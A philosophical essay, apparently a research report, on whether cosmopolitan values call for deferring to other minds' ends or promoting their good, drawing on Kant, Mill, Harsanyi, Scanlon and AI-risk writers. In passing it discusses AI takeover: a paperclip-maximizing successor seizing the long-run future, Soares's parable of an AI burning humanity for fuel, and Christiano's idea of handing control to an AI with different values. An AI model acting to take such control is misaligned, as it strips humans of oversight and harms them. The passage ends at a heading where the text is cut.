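# Respecting other minds' ends and promoting their good in cosmopolitan human values

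## The two attitudes and the cases that separate them

Cosmopolitan values give weight to all minds, including minds very unlike human ones. Someone who holds them wants things to go well for strangers, for animals, and for any aliens or artificial minds that may exist. But it can be hard to say what going well means, as a case that John Rawls described in 1971 shows. In the version given in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Well-Being*, a brilliant Harvard mathematician who knows all about her options develops an overriding desire to count the blades of grass on Harvard's lawns. Suppose she counts undisturbed until she dies, and the counting gives her no pleasure, teaches her nothing, and leaves her no time for friends. She gets exactly what she wanted, but it is unclear whether anything good has happened to her.

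One reaction is that she got what she wanted and that this counts for something. That reaction is *deference*: giving weight to another mind's ends because they are its ends, whatever they are. (An end is something a mind wants for its own sake.) Another reaction is that her life went to waste. That is *concern for goods*: caring that another mind attains things that are good for it, whether or not it chose them. The two attitudes usually agree, because most people want things that are good for them, such as health, company and interesting work. They conflict when a mind wants something worthless. The extreme case is a single-quantity maximizer, an agent whose only end is to make as much as possible of one thing, with paperclips as the standard example. Writers on artificial intelligence worry about such agents because one of them might become humanity's successor, a mind or civilization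 that takes control of the long-run future.

Deference has a weaker form, *forbearance*, which is not interfering with another mind's pursuit of its ends, and a stronger form, *assistance*, which is helping that mind achieve them. A groundskeeper who lets the mathematician onto the lawn forbears. If he also draws her a map of the lawns and puts off the mowing until she has finished, he assists. Evidence that people do one is not evidence that they do the other. People sometimes leave their neighbours' religions and hobbies alone for reasons unrelated to the neighbours' ends, such as disliking quarrels, fearing retaliation or doubting their own judgement. We can't infer from this whether they would spend money to help a neighbour pursue a hobby.

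The philosopher Joe Carlsmith, in *Being nicer than Clippy* (2024), uses the word "niceness" for both strengths. He means giving other agents' values some intrinsic weight. If aliens don't want to die, that is itself a reason not to kill them, though other reasons may outweigh it. Niceness, for him, includes not killing or oppressing agents with different values, and helping them on their own terms when doing so takes little sacrifice. A person could accept the ban on killing without seeing any reason to help.

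### Universal concern and respect for difference

The tension is much older than any worry about artificial minds. The word "cosmopolitan", meaning "citizen of the cosmos", goes back to the Cynics of the fourth century BC. In *Cosmopolitanism*, the philosopher Kwame Anthony Appiah (2006) finds two strands in the idea. The first, universal concern, is that people have obligations to others beyond their family, friends and fellow citizens. The second, respect for legitimate difference, is that people should take seriously the particular lives others lead, including the practices and beliefs that give those lives significance, and so should neither expect nor want everyone to converge on a single way of living. Other people, he writes, "often have the right to go their own way." He admits that the two strands will sometimes clash. Concern for everybody includes concern for people whose own customs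 serve them badly, but respect for difference is a reason to leave those customs alone.

Appiah discussed some hard cases with Yates (2009) in *Making Sense of Cosmopolitanism*. Saudi Arabia did not then let women drive. Appiah said he would question the rule with Saudi friends, and he was inclined to support women's organizations working in such places. On female genital cutting, he would support the local women's groups trying to stop it, because he thinks distant pronouncements by people who have not tried to understand the practice probably achieve less. In the case of genocide, he thinks the time for conversation is over. Outsiders should stop it if they have the resources, and otherwise impose whatever penalties they can.

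These examples are less helpful than they seem for telling the two attitudes apart, because in each of them some people thwart others. If a woman wants to drive and a rule forbids it, somebody is frustrating her end, so deference to her and concern for her good both count against the rule. Appiah limits respect to what is "legitimate", which excludes practices that deny anyone concern for their welfare. A better test is somebody who harms no one and wants a life that outsiders think poor.

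Appiah's closest example is the Amish, who keep the rest of the world at a distance. In HuffPost's *Cosmopolitanism and Difference*, he says they may live that way if they do their duty to everybody else, and that people must tolerate difference but need not celebrate it. This is forbearance without a promise of help. In the interview with Yates, he also allows for someone who believes there is one best way to live and hopes everyone will adopt it, as long as they adopt it because they have come to see that it is best. Someone concerned for other people's good may therefore try to persuade them but may not force them.

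Two things limit how far Appiah's view applies. He writes about human beings, and extending his respect to aliens or machines is a further step. Also, an Amish life, unlike a life of counting grass, contains family, faith and shared work, which most people would count as goods.

### What is good for someone

Whether the mathematician has lost anything depends on what makes a life go well for the person living it. Philosophers call this well-being, and they usually sort theories of it into three kinds.

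Hedonists hold that well-being is the greatest balance of pleasure over pain. In Jeremy Bentham's version, a pleasure counts for more the longer it lasts and the more intense it is. An odd consequence, noted in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, is that an oyster with a very faint pleasure would, if it lived long enough, have a better life than a person who flourished for eighty years. J. S. Mill tried to avoid this by ranking some pleasures higher in quality, though critics ask whether he was then still a hedonist. A more serious objection is Robert Nozick's experience machine, which gives its user the experience of writing a great novel, or of anything else the user values, while none of it really happens. Nozick thought that plugging in would be a big mistake. In PhilPeople's *Survey Results*, from a 2020 poll of philosophers, 77% leaned towards not entering the machine and 13% towards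 entering. For a hedonist, the verdict on the mathematician depends entirely on how the counting feels. If it made her blissful, her life would go well, and it would go equally well if she were only dreaming the lawn.

Desire theorists hold that well-being consists in getting what one wants. The theory can handle the experience machine, since a person who wants to write a great novel does not want to hallucinate having written one. But other cases have forced repeated revisions. If only present desires count, then a boy who is furious with his mother and wants to shoot himself to spite her is best off doing so. Adding up desires over a whole life avoids this result, but it implies that each dose improves the life of Derek Parfit's addict, who wakes every morning with a strong desire for a drug that gives him no pleasure and is always available. Giving priority to desires about one's life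 as a whole solves that problem, but it doesn't help with the orphan monk, who chooses to stay in the monastery because he has no conception of life as a cook or a gardener outside it. Theorists then turn to what people would want if they had full information, but the mathematician who wants to count grass already has full information. Some philosophers accept that counting is the best life for her, and Bruckner's *Quirky Desires and Well-Being* defends the desire theory against this sort of objection. Others think that people want to write a great novel because they think it worth doing, and that their wanting it is not what makes it worth doing.

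Objective list theorists hold that some things, such as knowledge and friendship, are good for people whether or not they enjoy or want them. Some explain the list by human nature, so that whatever perfects a human being is good for a person. It is hard to say what this implies for minds with other natures, and it might have the unwelcome implication that making paperclips is good for a mind whose nature is to make them. Critics call objective list theories elitist. One reply is to mix the theories, so that friendship benefits people only when they also enjoy it or want it. Another is that a theory can be elitist and true. Either way, accepting the theory doesn't justify forcing the mathematician off the lawn, because autonomy can be on the list, and a person can combine a very demanding view of the good life with a strict ban on paternalism, which means overriding or bypassing what someone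 wants for that person's own good. On some readings, Mill held this position. Concern for someone's good is therefore compatible with forbearance, since one can believe that the mathematician is wasting her life and still not interfere.

All three theories concern what is good *for* somebody, but something can be good without being good for anyone. If a Vermeer painting is beautiful with nobody there to see it, a world containing only that painting has some value, yet nobody is better off. G. E. Moore argued in 1903 that "good for me" makes no sense as a separate idea, because it can mean only that something is good and that I have it. The encyclopedia answers that this leaves out what is special about well-being, which is that its value is value for an individual. The distinction matters when we ask why a person might dislike a universe full of paperclips. They might dislike it because no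 mind in it has friends or understands anything, or simply because it is ugly and dull. Concern for goods covers the first reason. Distaste for the ugliness is a third attitude, which somebody could have without caring about other minds at all.

### The attitudes as sums over minds

Some notation makes the disagreement exact. Number the minds in an outcome from 1 to n. Let s_i be the degree, from 0 to 1, to which mind i's ends come about, and let g_i be the amount of good that mind i attains, which can be negative if its life is bad enough. Someone moved only by deference ranks outcomes by

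D = s_1 + s_2 + … + s_n

and someone moved only by concern for goods ranks them by

G = g_1 + g_2 + … + g_n.

Most people presumably hold both attitudes to some degree. If so, they rank outcomes by something like aD + bG, where a and b are the weights they give the two attitudes, and the question of which attitude human values contain becomes one of how large a and b are.

The mathematician can fill all four combinations. Her end stays the same throughout, and only her fate changes.

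| | Goods attained (g_i high) | Goods not attained (g_i near 0) |
|---|---|---|
| **Ends met (s_i near 1)** | She counts every lawn in the company of a friend she loves, and becomes a fine botanist on the way. | She counts every lawn alone, without pleasure, learning or friends. |
| **Ends not met (s_i near 0)** | The university fences off the lawns. She goes back to mathematics, proves theorems and makes friends, and still wishes she were counting. | She spends her life in a bare cell with no grass, no books and no company. |

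The informative comparison is between the lonely counter and the reluctant mathematician behind the fence, since counting with a friend is clearly better than sitting in the cell. Suppose, with invented numbers, that s_i = 1 and g_i = 0.1 for the counter, and s_i = 0.1 and g_i = 0.9 for the mathematician. Someone who ranks outcomes by aD + bG then favours leaving the lawns open if 0.9a is greater than 0.8b. So a person who would put up the fence must weight goods more heavily than ends. We learn less from someone who would leave the lawns open, since they might only be following a general rule against interfering.

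The entries also depend on the theory of well-being. On the simplest desire theory, g_i is s_i on another scale, so the lonely counter is doing very well and the two attitudes never conflict. Anyone who sees her life as a waste has already rejected that theory. But even a desire theorist has a reason to keep the two quantities apart, because many ends concern things outside the life of the one who has them. Parfit imagined meeting a stranger with what seems to be a fatal disease and wanting very much for the stranger to recover. They never meet again, and the stranger recovers without Parfit ever hearing of it. Parfit's wish has been fulfilled, but it is hard to believe that this made his own life any better. The same seems true of a wish for paperclips in distant galaxies.

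Adding up s_i also has problems. Maximizing D alone is close to preference utilitarianism, which Carlsmith thinks fails in its pure form because of possible people, paperclip maximizers and sadists. The sum goes up whenever somebody creates a new mind with an easily satisfied wish, so one easy way to raise it is to create many minds that want almost nothing. A torturer's success also counts as a gain, even when the victim's larger loss makes the total fall. Carlsmith concludes that others' preferences should have some weight of their own but shouldn't be the only thing that matters. This claim is more modest than maximizing D, and most of the evidence about human deference can support at most the modest claim.

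The sum does not include forbearance, because D measures outcomes and forbearance is about how one acts. Defining forbearance requires a baseline, so let s_i(0) be how far mind i would get if others left it alone. Forbearance then means, roughly, not pushing s_i below s_i(0), and assistance means putting some weight on raising s_i above it. A weak mind in a harsh place may have a very low s_i(0), and perfect forbearance would leave it there.

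### Why the question is about human values

This report asks what humans value because there may be no fact, independent of anyone's values, about which attitude is correct. Carlsmith, in *Deep atheism and AI risk*, describes a view on which there is no such fact, which he finds in the writings of the AI theorist Eliezer Yudkowsky. On this view, intelligence can discover how the world works and clarify the logic of an argument, but it can't by itself give an agent goals. Those come from values the agent already has, which in humans came from evolution and circumstance. This is a form of moral anti-realism, the view that no values exist independently of the agents who hold them. If it is right, a successor can be good or bad only by someone's values, and a universe of paperclips would be very good by the values of a paperclip maximizer.

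Most philosophers do not accept the premise. In the 2020 survey, PhilPeople found that 62% of respondents accepted or leaned towards moral realism and 26% towards anti-realism. The gap is a little misleading, though, because Carlsmith's serious disagreement is with non-naturalists, who think that moral truths exist beyond the natural world. He thinks that once a realist drops that claim, the position is hard to tell apart from Yudkowsky's. On a more detailed question in the same survey, 27% leaned towards non-naturalism and 32% towards naturalist realism.

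On one version of non-naturalism, any sufficiently intelligent being comes to see the moral truth and act on it, just as aliens would presumably agree with humans about arithmetic, so a successor with a worthless goal would eventually correct itself. On a weaker version, the successor would learn the moral truth and not care. Realists of either sort still have to work from human judgements about cases, since they have little else to go on, so what people value when they think about the grass-counter is evidence for them too. Anti-realists need the same information because human values are the standard that humans will apply.

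Judging a successor by human values is not selfish, because human values are not all about humans. Nate Soares, who wrote the 2025 book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* with Yudkowsky, uses ice cream to distinguish two kinds of human desire. Some are like wanting vanilla. Others are like wanting everybody to have an ice cream that they enjoy, and wanting alien minds to feel their own alien satisfaction when their alien desires come true. The second kind is still a human desire, and other minds may not share it. Humans may wish an ant queen well even though she will not wish them well in return. Soares claims that intelligence does not automatically bring this kind of care, so a successor will have it only if somebody works out how to build it in.

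His wording leaves open which attitude he has in mind, because an alien's desire is fulfilled, which raises s_i, and an alien feels satisfied, which on most theories raises g_i. The same ambiguity appears in *Why don't you care about the values of any entities*, on the If Anyone Builds It site, the book's online supplement. Yudkowsky and Soares say there that they care about the "welfare of minds in general", and they describe cosmopolitanism as respect and appreciation for value systems very different from one's own. They also warn of a "cosmic paradox of tolerance": most possible minds are not cosmopolitan, so people who want a future with many kinds of minds cannot hand sole control to just any mind. Both attitudes support the warning, because a single mind with all the power could both frustrate everyone else's ends and deprive them of goods.

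The supplement reprints a parable that Soares wrote in 2023. An AI burns humanity and young alien civilizations for fuel, then fills galaxy after galaxy with elaborate puppet shows that satisfy drives it picked up in training. The AI has no feelings, and nobody is watching the shows. Soares means this outcome to be horrible, and it is, for two reasons. The killing thwarts the ends of every human and alien in the story, which is enough to make it wrong by the standard of deference. The shows, with nobody to experience them, are a failure by the standard of concern for goods, and would be even if the AI had never hurt anybody. To find out how much of the horror comes from this second failure, one would have to consider the story without the killing.

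## Philosophical arguments for deferring to other minds' ends

We don't need a theory to see why the AI in Soares's parable should not have burned its neighbours. It is harder to explain why anyone should care whether a stranger gets what she wants when all she wants is to count grass. Philosophers have offered several arguments that we should care. Some support only not interfering with other people's ends, while others also support helping to achieve them, and almost everyone who makes these arguments wants to exclude certain ends.

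### Kant and permissible ends

In the *Metaphysics of Morals* (1797), Immanuel Kant names two ends that everybody has a duty to adopt, one's own perfection and the happiness of others. The two cannot trade places. People want their own happiness anyway, so it makes no sense to call it a duty, and nobody can perfect another person, because a person's perfection consists in setting ends for himself by his own idea of duty. Baron and Fahmy, in *Beneficence and Other Duties of Love in The Metaphysics of Morals*, work out what this implies for helping people. In steps, the argument is:

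1. Everyone has a duty to make other people's happiness one of their own ends.
2. A person's happiness consists of what that person counts as belonging to it.
3. Therefore everyone has a duty to make other people's ends their own, provided that those ends are permissible.

This is a duty of assistance. Kant writes of helping people "in need", which Baron and Fahmy think includes help with personal projects as well as in emergencies. Kant rejects paternalism towards adults, except the insane: "I can benefit him only in accordance with his concepts of happiness." So a Kantian groundskeeper has some reason to draw the mathematician her map.

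However, the word "permissible" excludes many ends. Kant considers a policy immoral if one could not consistently will that everybody act on it, or if it treats people as mere means. A torturer's end therefore gets no weight, however badly he wants it and however many torturers share it. Most people will welcome that result, but it comes from a separate theory of right and wrong that Kant applies before he asks anyone to help, not from respect for the torturer's ends.

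Worthless ends pass the Kantian test. Counting grass wrongs nobody, and neither does making paperclips out of one's own steel. An agent that maximizes a single quantity, such as the number of paperclips, is a harder case, because the matter it could use includes other people's houses and bodies. A Kantian could help it fill a warehouse with paperclips but would have to oppose its larger project of making as many as possible.

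Kant loosens the duty in two further ways. A helper may refuse people what they think will make them happy if he disagrees and they have no right to it. The duty is also "wide", meaning that no rule fixes exactly how or how much one must help. A groundskeeper who expects the counting to make the mathematician miserable may therefore decline to draw the map and spend the afternoon helping a colleague move house. Although the recipient decides what counts as a benefit to her, the helper chooses which benefits to provide, so he has no duty to bring about whatever she wants.

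It is also unclear how far Kant's argument extends. He sometimes uses "happiness" to mean the satisfaction of one's inclinations and sometimes to mean a lasting satisfaction with one's state. In the second sense, a false report of distant paperclips would make a paperclip maximizer as happy as real ones would. Kant's respect is also owed to beings who set their own ends. These plausibly include intelligent aliens, but may not include a machine whose makers gave it one goal that it cannot reconsider. A critic could reply that evolution fixed many human ends in a similar way.

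### Liberty and neutrality

John Stuart Mill's *On Liberty* (1859) is the classic defence of leaving people alone. His case is roughly this:

1. Adults know their own circumstances and feelings better than outsiders do, so outsiders who interfere for an adult's own good usually get it wrong.
2. People develop by choosing for themselves, and everyone can learn from the experiments in living that others make.
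3. Therefore society should not force adults to do things for their own good, and may use force only to prevent harm to others.

Later liberals, such as Ronald Dworkin, defended a related principle for governments, usually called neutrality. They argued that a government owes equal respect to citizens who disagree about how to live. If it favours one way of living on the ground that it is better, it fails to respect those who live differently. So it should not justify its laws by claims about which lives are best.

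Both conclusions are about what others must not do, and Mill makes clear how little help he requires of them. The friends of someone who lives badly may plead with her or avoid her company. They may even favour other people over her in optional kindnesses, "except those which tend to his improvement." Mill thus combines forbearance with concern for goods. He would let the mathematician count, and he would let her friends withhold the map and buy her a ticket to a mathematics conference.

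Mill's premises also depend on facts about human beings. A much stronger mind might predict what would satisfy a person better than she can herself, and premise 1 would then give it no reason not to interfere. Premise 2 values liberty for its effects on character and knowledge. The utility Mill appeals to throughout is "grounded on the permanent interests of man as a progressive being", and a machine that has made paperclips for a million years is not obviously progressing. Mill goes further in one place, writing that a sensible person's way of arranging his life is best "because it is his own mode", whatever its other merits. This is real deference, though Mill asks only that the person be free to live that way.

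Carlsmith applies the liberal idea to minds with strange values, including an imagined group of law-abiding humans who love paperclips. He defines "meddling preferences" as preferences about what other people do within a sphere that is properly theirs, such as their bodies or their gardens. Many theories of what makes the world good are meddling in this sense, since they rank worlds partly by what happens in everybody's garden. A liberal may privately agree with such a ranking and still not interfere in other people's gardens.

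But a rule against meddling works only once we know what belongs to whom. Carlsmith admits that this is a hard question, and wonders whether wild animals have rights to their territory and whether it is acceptable to tax rich paperclip-makers to help poor staple-makers. The long-run future makes the question harder, because nobody owns the distant galaxies, and respecting what others already own doesn't determine who should get them.

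Liberals do support some help. John Rawls wanted a fair distribution of goods such as income and opportunity because they are useful for almost any plan of life. The mathematician would get her share and could spend it on a magnifying glass, but she would have no claim to more if her plans were expensive. Similarly, in T. M. Scanlon's example, a man who would go hungry to build a monument to his god has a stronger claim to food than to help with the monument. Liberals of this kind would provide general-purpose means and leave each person responsible for how far she achieves her ends.

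### Adding up preferences

Preference utilitarians ask for much more:

1. A person's own preferences settle what is good for that person.
2. We should bring about as much good as possible, counting everyone equally.
3. Therefore we should satisfy preferences as far as possible, whoever has them and whatever they are for.

This amounts to maximizing D, the sum of every mind's success in its ends. In *Artificial Intelligence, Humanistic Ethics*, the philosopher John Tasioulas writes that this approach has considerable influence in the ethics of AI, but he thinks it is open to serious objections.

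The economist John Harsanyi gave premise 1 its best-known form. He called it the principle of preference autonomy and wrote that in judging what is good for someone, "the ultimate criterion can only be his own wants and his own preferences." De Vita quotes this passage in *Individual preferences and social justice* and finds it disturbing.

In *Utilities, Preferences, and Substantive Goods* (1992), Harsanyi argues that friendship is a great good for human beings but would have no intrinsic value for solitary creatures that had no desire for company and could not enjoy it. Science would likewise have no intrinsic value for creatures without curiosity. He also imagines a gifted young man, Peter, who could become a mathematician or a historian and chooses history. An observer might rightly think that Peter has misjudged his abilities or his job prospects. But if Peter has no wish to choose by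 the intrinsic worth of the two subjects, Harsanyi cannot see how anybody could show that he should have chosen on that basis.

It is difficult to say which things have preferences. Daniel Dennett argued that we can attribute desires to a system when doing so helps us predict its behavior. On a loose reading, this means that thermostats and corporations have desires too, yet few people feel obliged to satisfy a thermostat's desires. One response is to count only the preferences of conscious beings, but then having a preference is not enough to give it weight.

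Philosophers usually revise preference-based accounts of a person's good to handle preferences that seem defective, since people often want things by mistake. In Harsanyi's example, Ron has pneumonia and asks for medicine B because he wrongly believes it works better than medicine A. His actual preference is for B, but his *informed preference*, the one he would have if he knew the relevant facts and made full use of them, is for A. Harsanyi defines a person's good by informed preferences alone.

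For Ron this is harmless, since he wants to get well and is wrong only about how. In other cases we have to work out what a person would want if she knew more, and one of Harsanyi's methods is to look at what other knowledgeable people want. If most of them value something highly and one person takes no interest in it, he thinks it reasonable to assume that she would value it too if she were better informed, unless some special disability would keep her from enjoying it. This method indirectly lets the majority's tastes influence our judgment of what she would want. It also gives no guidance about the first alien anyone meets, since we wouldn't know what others of its kind want.

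Harsanyi also discounts "spurious" preferences, such as a neurotic's compulsion to keep washing his hands. The more incomprehensible and pointless a behaviour looks, the more he suspects a psychological disturbance, and he says Rawls's grass-counter "certainly" belongs in this class. So when what a person wants seems to differ from what is good for her, he does not let her wants decide. The same test would disadvantage an alien, whose ends might look pointless to us merely because we are a different kind of creature.

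Harsanyi's view of how we should act is close to Mill's. He thinks we may refuse to buy an alcoholic another drink, but may not forcibly stop him from drinking unless he would do himself utterly intolerable damage or seriously harm bystanders. In effect, Harsanyi would let people act on their actual preferences but help them satisfy only their informed ones.

### Sadists

Better information does not remove every troubling preference, since a cruel person may know exactly what he is doing. Carlsmith was put off pure preference utilitarianism by the case of sadists. Suppose that a sadist wants there to be suffering in a patch of desert he will never see. A preference utilitarian can answer that the victim's preference not to suffer is surely stronger, but nothing in the theory guarantees this, and there might be more than one sadist. If enough sadists across the universe wanted suffering in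 that same patch, torturing someone there would maximize the satisfaction of preferences, even though none of the sadists could find out about it or get any pleasure from it.

Now suppose the distant crowd wants the patch covered in paperclips, and one conservationist wants it left as sand. If the wishes are as strong as before, a preference utilitarian has to treat the two cases alike, because all that matters under the theory is who wants what and how much. Most people would think the conservationist was unlucky but the torture was an atrocity. Anyone who thinks so believes that suffering matters beyond how strongly the victim wants to avoid it.

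Adding concern for goods to the sum is not enough. Suppose someone ranks outcomes by aD + bG and, again with invented numbers, torture lowers the victim's s_i by 1 and g_i by 10, while it raises each sadist's s_i by 0.001 and leaves his g_i unchanged. The torture then counts as an improvement if there are more than 1,000(a + 10b)/a sadists, which is 11,000 when a and b are equal. A larger b raises this number, but as long as a is above zero, some number of sadists would be enough.

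Harsanyi's solution, in a 1977 essay, was to leave antisocial preferences such as sadism, envy and malice out of the sum. He argued that moral concern for others rests on goodwill, and that goodwill towards one person cannot oblige us to help him hurt another out of malice. By 1992, he was excluding all "external" preferences, a term that usually covers any preference about how other people fare. This also excludes a lot of ordinary kindness. If a mother prefers a university place for her daughter to a holiday for herself, only her wish for the holiday counts as hers.

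Either exclusion gives up strict deference, because the sadist also has ends and we are choosing to ignore them. One rule that might exclude him without judging what he wants is to ignore any wish for someone else's wish to fail. But this rule would also exclude wanting to win at chess, and it would allow the wish of an artist who has no interest in anyone's pain but loves a sound that only screaming people can make.

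Forbearance handles this case better. If we refuse the sadists, each stays at s_i(0), the level he would have been at if we had left him alone, whereas torture would push the victim far below that level. Somebody who only forbears never has to hurt one person to please others. But if a sadist already has a victim, leaving the sadist alone means abandoning the victim, so a defender of forbearance needs something like Mill's exception for harm to others.

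### Wishes about distant things

A less dramatic objection concerns wishes about things remote from the wisher's own life, like Parfit's wish that a stranger recover. If fulfilling such a wish does nothing for the person who has it, why should anyone go to trouble over it for his sake?

Harsanyi thinks the problem hardly arises because, he suggests, sensible people give very low priority to wishes about the distant future or remote parts of the universe, so these wishes barely affect their utility. He excludes such wishes from the social total in any case. This may be right about most people, but a paperclip maximizer cares about little else, so setting aside its remote ends would leave almost nothing to defer to.

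Someone who defers can reply that the point of deference was never to benefit people. Suppose a woman asks her friends to give to famine relief instead of buying her a birthday present. A friend who buys her a scarf anyway, because famine relief does nothing for *her*, may well have benefited her, but he has ignored her request. We also carry out people's wills after they die. These cases don't clearly support the reply, because famine relief is worth supporting whoever asks for it, and wills have legal force. A cleaner test would be a stranger's wish for something distant and pointless, which nobody had promised to fulfil. Plausibly, many people would do a small favour of that kind but balk at a large one.

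The forum essay *In the Name of All That Needs Saving* describes a compromise along these lines. Each agent gets its own region, which runs exactly as the agent wishes. The agent's preferences about the rest of the universe, including parts it cannot observe, also count, but only weakly and only where they do not conflict with what the inhabitants want. A paperclip maximizer would have its own region and might also get a few paperclips on planets whose inhabitants did not object.

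### The golden rule

People often defend deference by imagining that they are the weaker party:

1. We should treat others as we would want them to treat us if our positions were reversed.
2. If a much stronger mind had us in its power, we would want it to serve our ends and not its own idea of our good.
3. Therefore, when we are the stronger party, we should serve the ends of the weaker.

Harsanyi thought of his own theory this way. In a passage that Heath (1988) quotes, he claims that we do justice to the golden rule only if we judge outcomes by the wants and preferences of the people they affect.

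Premise 2 is partly right. If a mind as far above us as we are above fish regarded marriage, football and philosophy much as we regard counting grass, and put us in tanks that kept us blissful for our own good, most of us would object. But we also would not want it to do whatever we happened to ask. Mill thought that an officer may seize a man who is about to step onto an unsafe bridge, if there is no time to warn him, because the man does not want to fall into the river. Harsanyi describes a drug addict who has decided after careful thought to give up his habit but cannot resist the next dose. Such an addict would presumably want a stronger mind to follow his considered judgement rather than his craving.

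People may want something different when they are the stronger party. In a discussion of *Cosmopolitan values don't come free*, one participant said they might pay $5 to satisfy the preferences of all fish, but not if the same $5 could satisfy them in a way that eventually led the fish to learn the meaning of friendship. By the golden rule, that person should be content for a more powerful mind to satisfy our preferences in a way that eventually teaches us whatever it has in place of friendship. We might be grateful if we came to agree that this was better, but if it turned out to be paperclips, we would probably wish the mind had only satisfied our preferences.

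The golden rule cannot settle the choice between deference and concern for goods, because it doesn't specify how much of ourselves to keep when we imagine being someone else. Someone who imagines being on the lawn with her own values wants a friend to rescue her, but if she imagines having the mathematician's values, she wants a map. Harsanyi favors the second approach. He says that to compare two people, we should imagine being in each one's circumstances with that person's attitudes, and set our own aside as far as we can. Even he finds this hard. In the same discussion he says that the values of Socrates are presumably much superior to those of a pleasure-seeking fool, which is odd because he rejects any such ranking in Peter's case.

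Kant objected that a criminal could use the Golden Rule against the judge who sentences him, and that many people would gladly go without help if that excused them from giving any. The second objection is a problem for anyone who wants to derive a duty to help others from the rule, since a self-sufficient mind could follow it and never help anybody.

The AI researcher Paul Christiano applies the golden rule to aliens. He finds the rule compelling even when nobody can repay him, and says he wants to relieve the suffering of very poor people largely because he would have wanted them to do the same for him if their situations were reversed. He would be uneasy about the people of Earth cheating the people of Alpha Centauri, for many of the same reasons he would be uneasy about one country cheating another. He suggests that our relationship with an AI whose values differ from ours might be similar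 to our relationship with aliens. In his view, humans hold all the power only because they got here first, and a "good cosmic citizen" might hand control to such an AI rather than run a significant risk of extinction.

Christiano does not extend this to every mind. He thinks the argument would be extremely compelling if the AI were a random draw from the same range of possible civilizations as humanity, but the AI almost certainly would not be. In a more speculative version, each civilization simulates another and hands over its planet only after checking that the simulated civilization would do the same in its place. Without the check, generous civilizations would lose their planets to selfish ones. A paperclip maximizer would presumably fail the check, unless it expected to get more paperclips by passing.

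A reader asked Christiano whether the golden rule was part of his values or a policy for achieving them. He answered that the intuition comes before any such distinction, and that if decision theory turned out to explain it, the intuition would be weaker evidence about what he values. An agent with no regard for other minds' ends might follow the golden rule because agents who follow it do better, so the distinction matters to the question of what human values contain.

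### If no end is objectively better

The last argument starts from moral anti-realism:

1. No end is objectively better than any other.
2. So if we rank another mind's end below our own, we have nothing behind the ranking except our own preferences.
3. To act on such a ranking is to impose our will on that mind.
4. We should not impose our will on other minds.
5. Therefore we should give all ends equal weight.

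Carlsmith sees why this is attractive. Someone who dislikes imposing an arbitrary will on the world can instead act on a compromise among everyone's wills, which seems to restore some of the objectivity lost under anti-realism.

But step 4 is itself a value judgement. If no value is objectively better than any other, then the value of not imposing is no better than the rest, and a mind that does not hold it makes no mistake by ignoring it. A paperclip maximizer could accept the first three steps and go on making paperclips. In *Morality* (1972), Bernard Williams found the same flaw in a popular kind of relativism. Its supporters claim that "right" can only mean right for a given society, and conclude that it is wrong to interfere with other societies, using "wrong" in a sense that is not relative to any society.

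A neutral policy also requires choices that are not neutral. Somebody has to decide how to compare the strength of different minds' wishes, and whether an AI that makes a thousand copies of itself gets a thousand votes. In the sum D, every s_i ranges from 0 to 1, so complete success counts the same for a grass-counter as for a maximizer that wants the whole universe. A person can defend that choice only by appealing to equality or something else she values.

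Step 3 is also doubtful. A foundation that funds hospitals and turns down stamp collectors has ranked the collectors' ends below its own, but it has not imposed anything on them, and they can go on collecting. So even someone who accepts step 4 only has a reason not to impose on others, and is still free to decide whom to help and with what.

Harsanyi makes a more careful argument from similar ideas. He thinks it would be a morally unacceptable imposition to ask a competent adult to live by our values. He also thinks we have no rational grounds for using our values to define her real interests unless we can show that they are a superior standard, and he cannot imagine how we could show this. If he is right, our values do not determine what is good for her. But this does not settle why we should promote what is good for her instead of promoting friendship or knowledge wherever we can. Anti-realists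 have to answer that question from their own values.

An anti-realist who drags the mathematician off the lawn cannot claim, as a realist can, to act for the sake of what is truly good. She has to admit that she is acting on what she herself cares about, and some people may find this uncomfortable enough to leave the mathematician alone. Others may find that they care more about friendship and understanding than about neutrality, and anti-realism gives them no reason to change their minds. We can learn which reaction is more common only from evidence about what people value.

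## Philosophical arguments for caring whether others attain good things

In *Preference and urgency*, Scanlon (1975) argued against the idea that the strength of people's claims depends on the strength of their preferences. He used the example of a man who goes hungry to build a monument to his god. Suppose a stranger is willing to help this man. If she went by what he wants most, she would carry stones, since he has chosen the monument over meals. But most people think he has a stronger claim on her for food.

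Scanlon points out that almost every moral theory needs some standard for comparing what different people stand to gain or lose. He calls a standard *subjective* if it depends only on those people's preferences, and *objective* otherwise. Suppose a man prefers help with a monument to help getting food. On a subjective standard, his claim to help with the monument would be at least as strong as his claim to food. But his claim to food seems stronger, so the standard we use must be at least partly objective. Scanlon calls the strength of a claim its "urgency". According to Porter's (2024) explanation in *Enacted appreciation and the meta-normative structure of urgency*, other people owe us support with our urgent interests, while help with the rest is optional.

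Thomas Nagel later drew a similar contrast. If he has a bad headache, anyone has a reason to want it to stop, but if he badly wants to climb Kilimanjaro, other people have very little reason to care whether he gets to the top. Daniel Hausman thinks that when the Boston Red Sox won the World Series in 2004, their fans' happiness gave even Yankees supporters some reason to think the win a good thing, but the mere fact that the fans got what they wanted gave other people no reason at all.

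The monument case supports something weaker than Hausman's view, because a weaker claim to help can still be a claim. It concerns only what people owe each other, so a stranger might still do something kind by carrying stones. The case also doesn't show that others may interfere with the man's choices. If the stranger brings him bread and he trades it for marble, she may decide to bring less next week, but nothing in the example entitles her to make him eat or to knock the monument down.

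The case may also have little to do with what is good for the man. People of different faiths can agree to feed each other, since food is useful whatever they believe, but they could hardly agree to build each other's monuments. And if people's claims to help grew with their desires, whoever had the grandest project would get the most help, and everyone would have a motive to exaggerate. Someone who cared only about people's ends could accept both reasons for giving food priority. Scanlon conceded that the reasons for using an objective standard seemed inconclusive and possibly circular.

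Scanlon (1996) returned to the subject twenty-one years later in *The Status of Well-Being*. He argues that the measures of well-being used in moral arguments already reflect ideas about what we owe each other, and that one life can be much better than another for the person living it even though both score the same on those measures. On this view, the monument could be the best thing in the man's life without being a stranger's responsibility. Scanlon thinks strangers owe each other specific things, such as relief from pain when providing it requires little sacrifice, but he doubts that they have any general duty to promote each other's well-being.

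Scanlon imagines having good reason to become an artist or a labour organizer, although it will probably make his life worse overall, and being unable to do it without help from friends or family. He thinks they may have reason to help, depending on the relationship. So it might be right for a stranger to give someone food and for a friend to give him stones for his monument. The monument case is therefore good evidence about claims between strangers, but weaker evidence about whether people care more for others' goods than for their ends.

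### Care and respect

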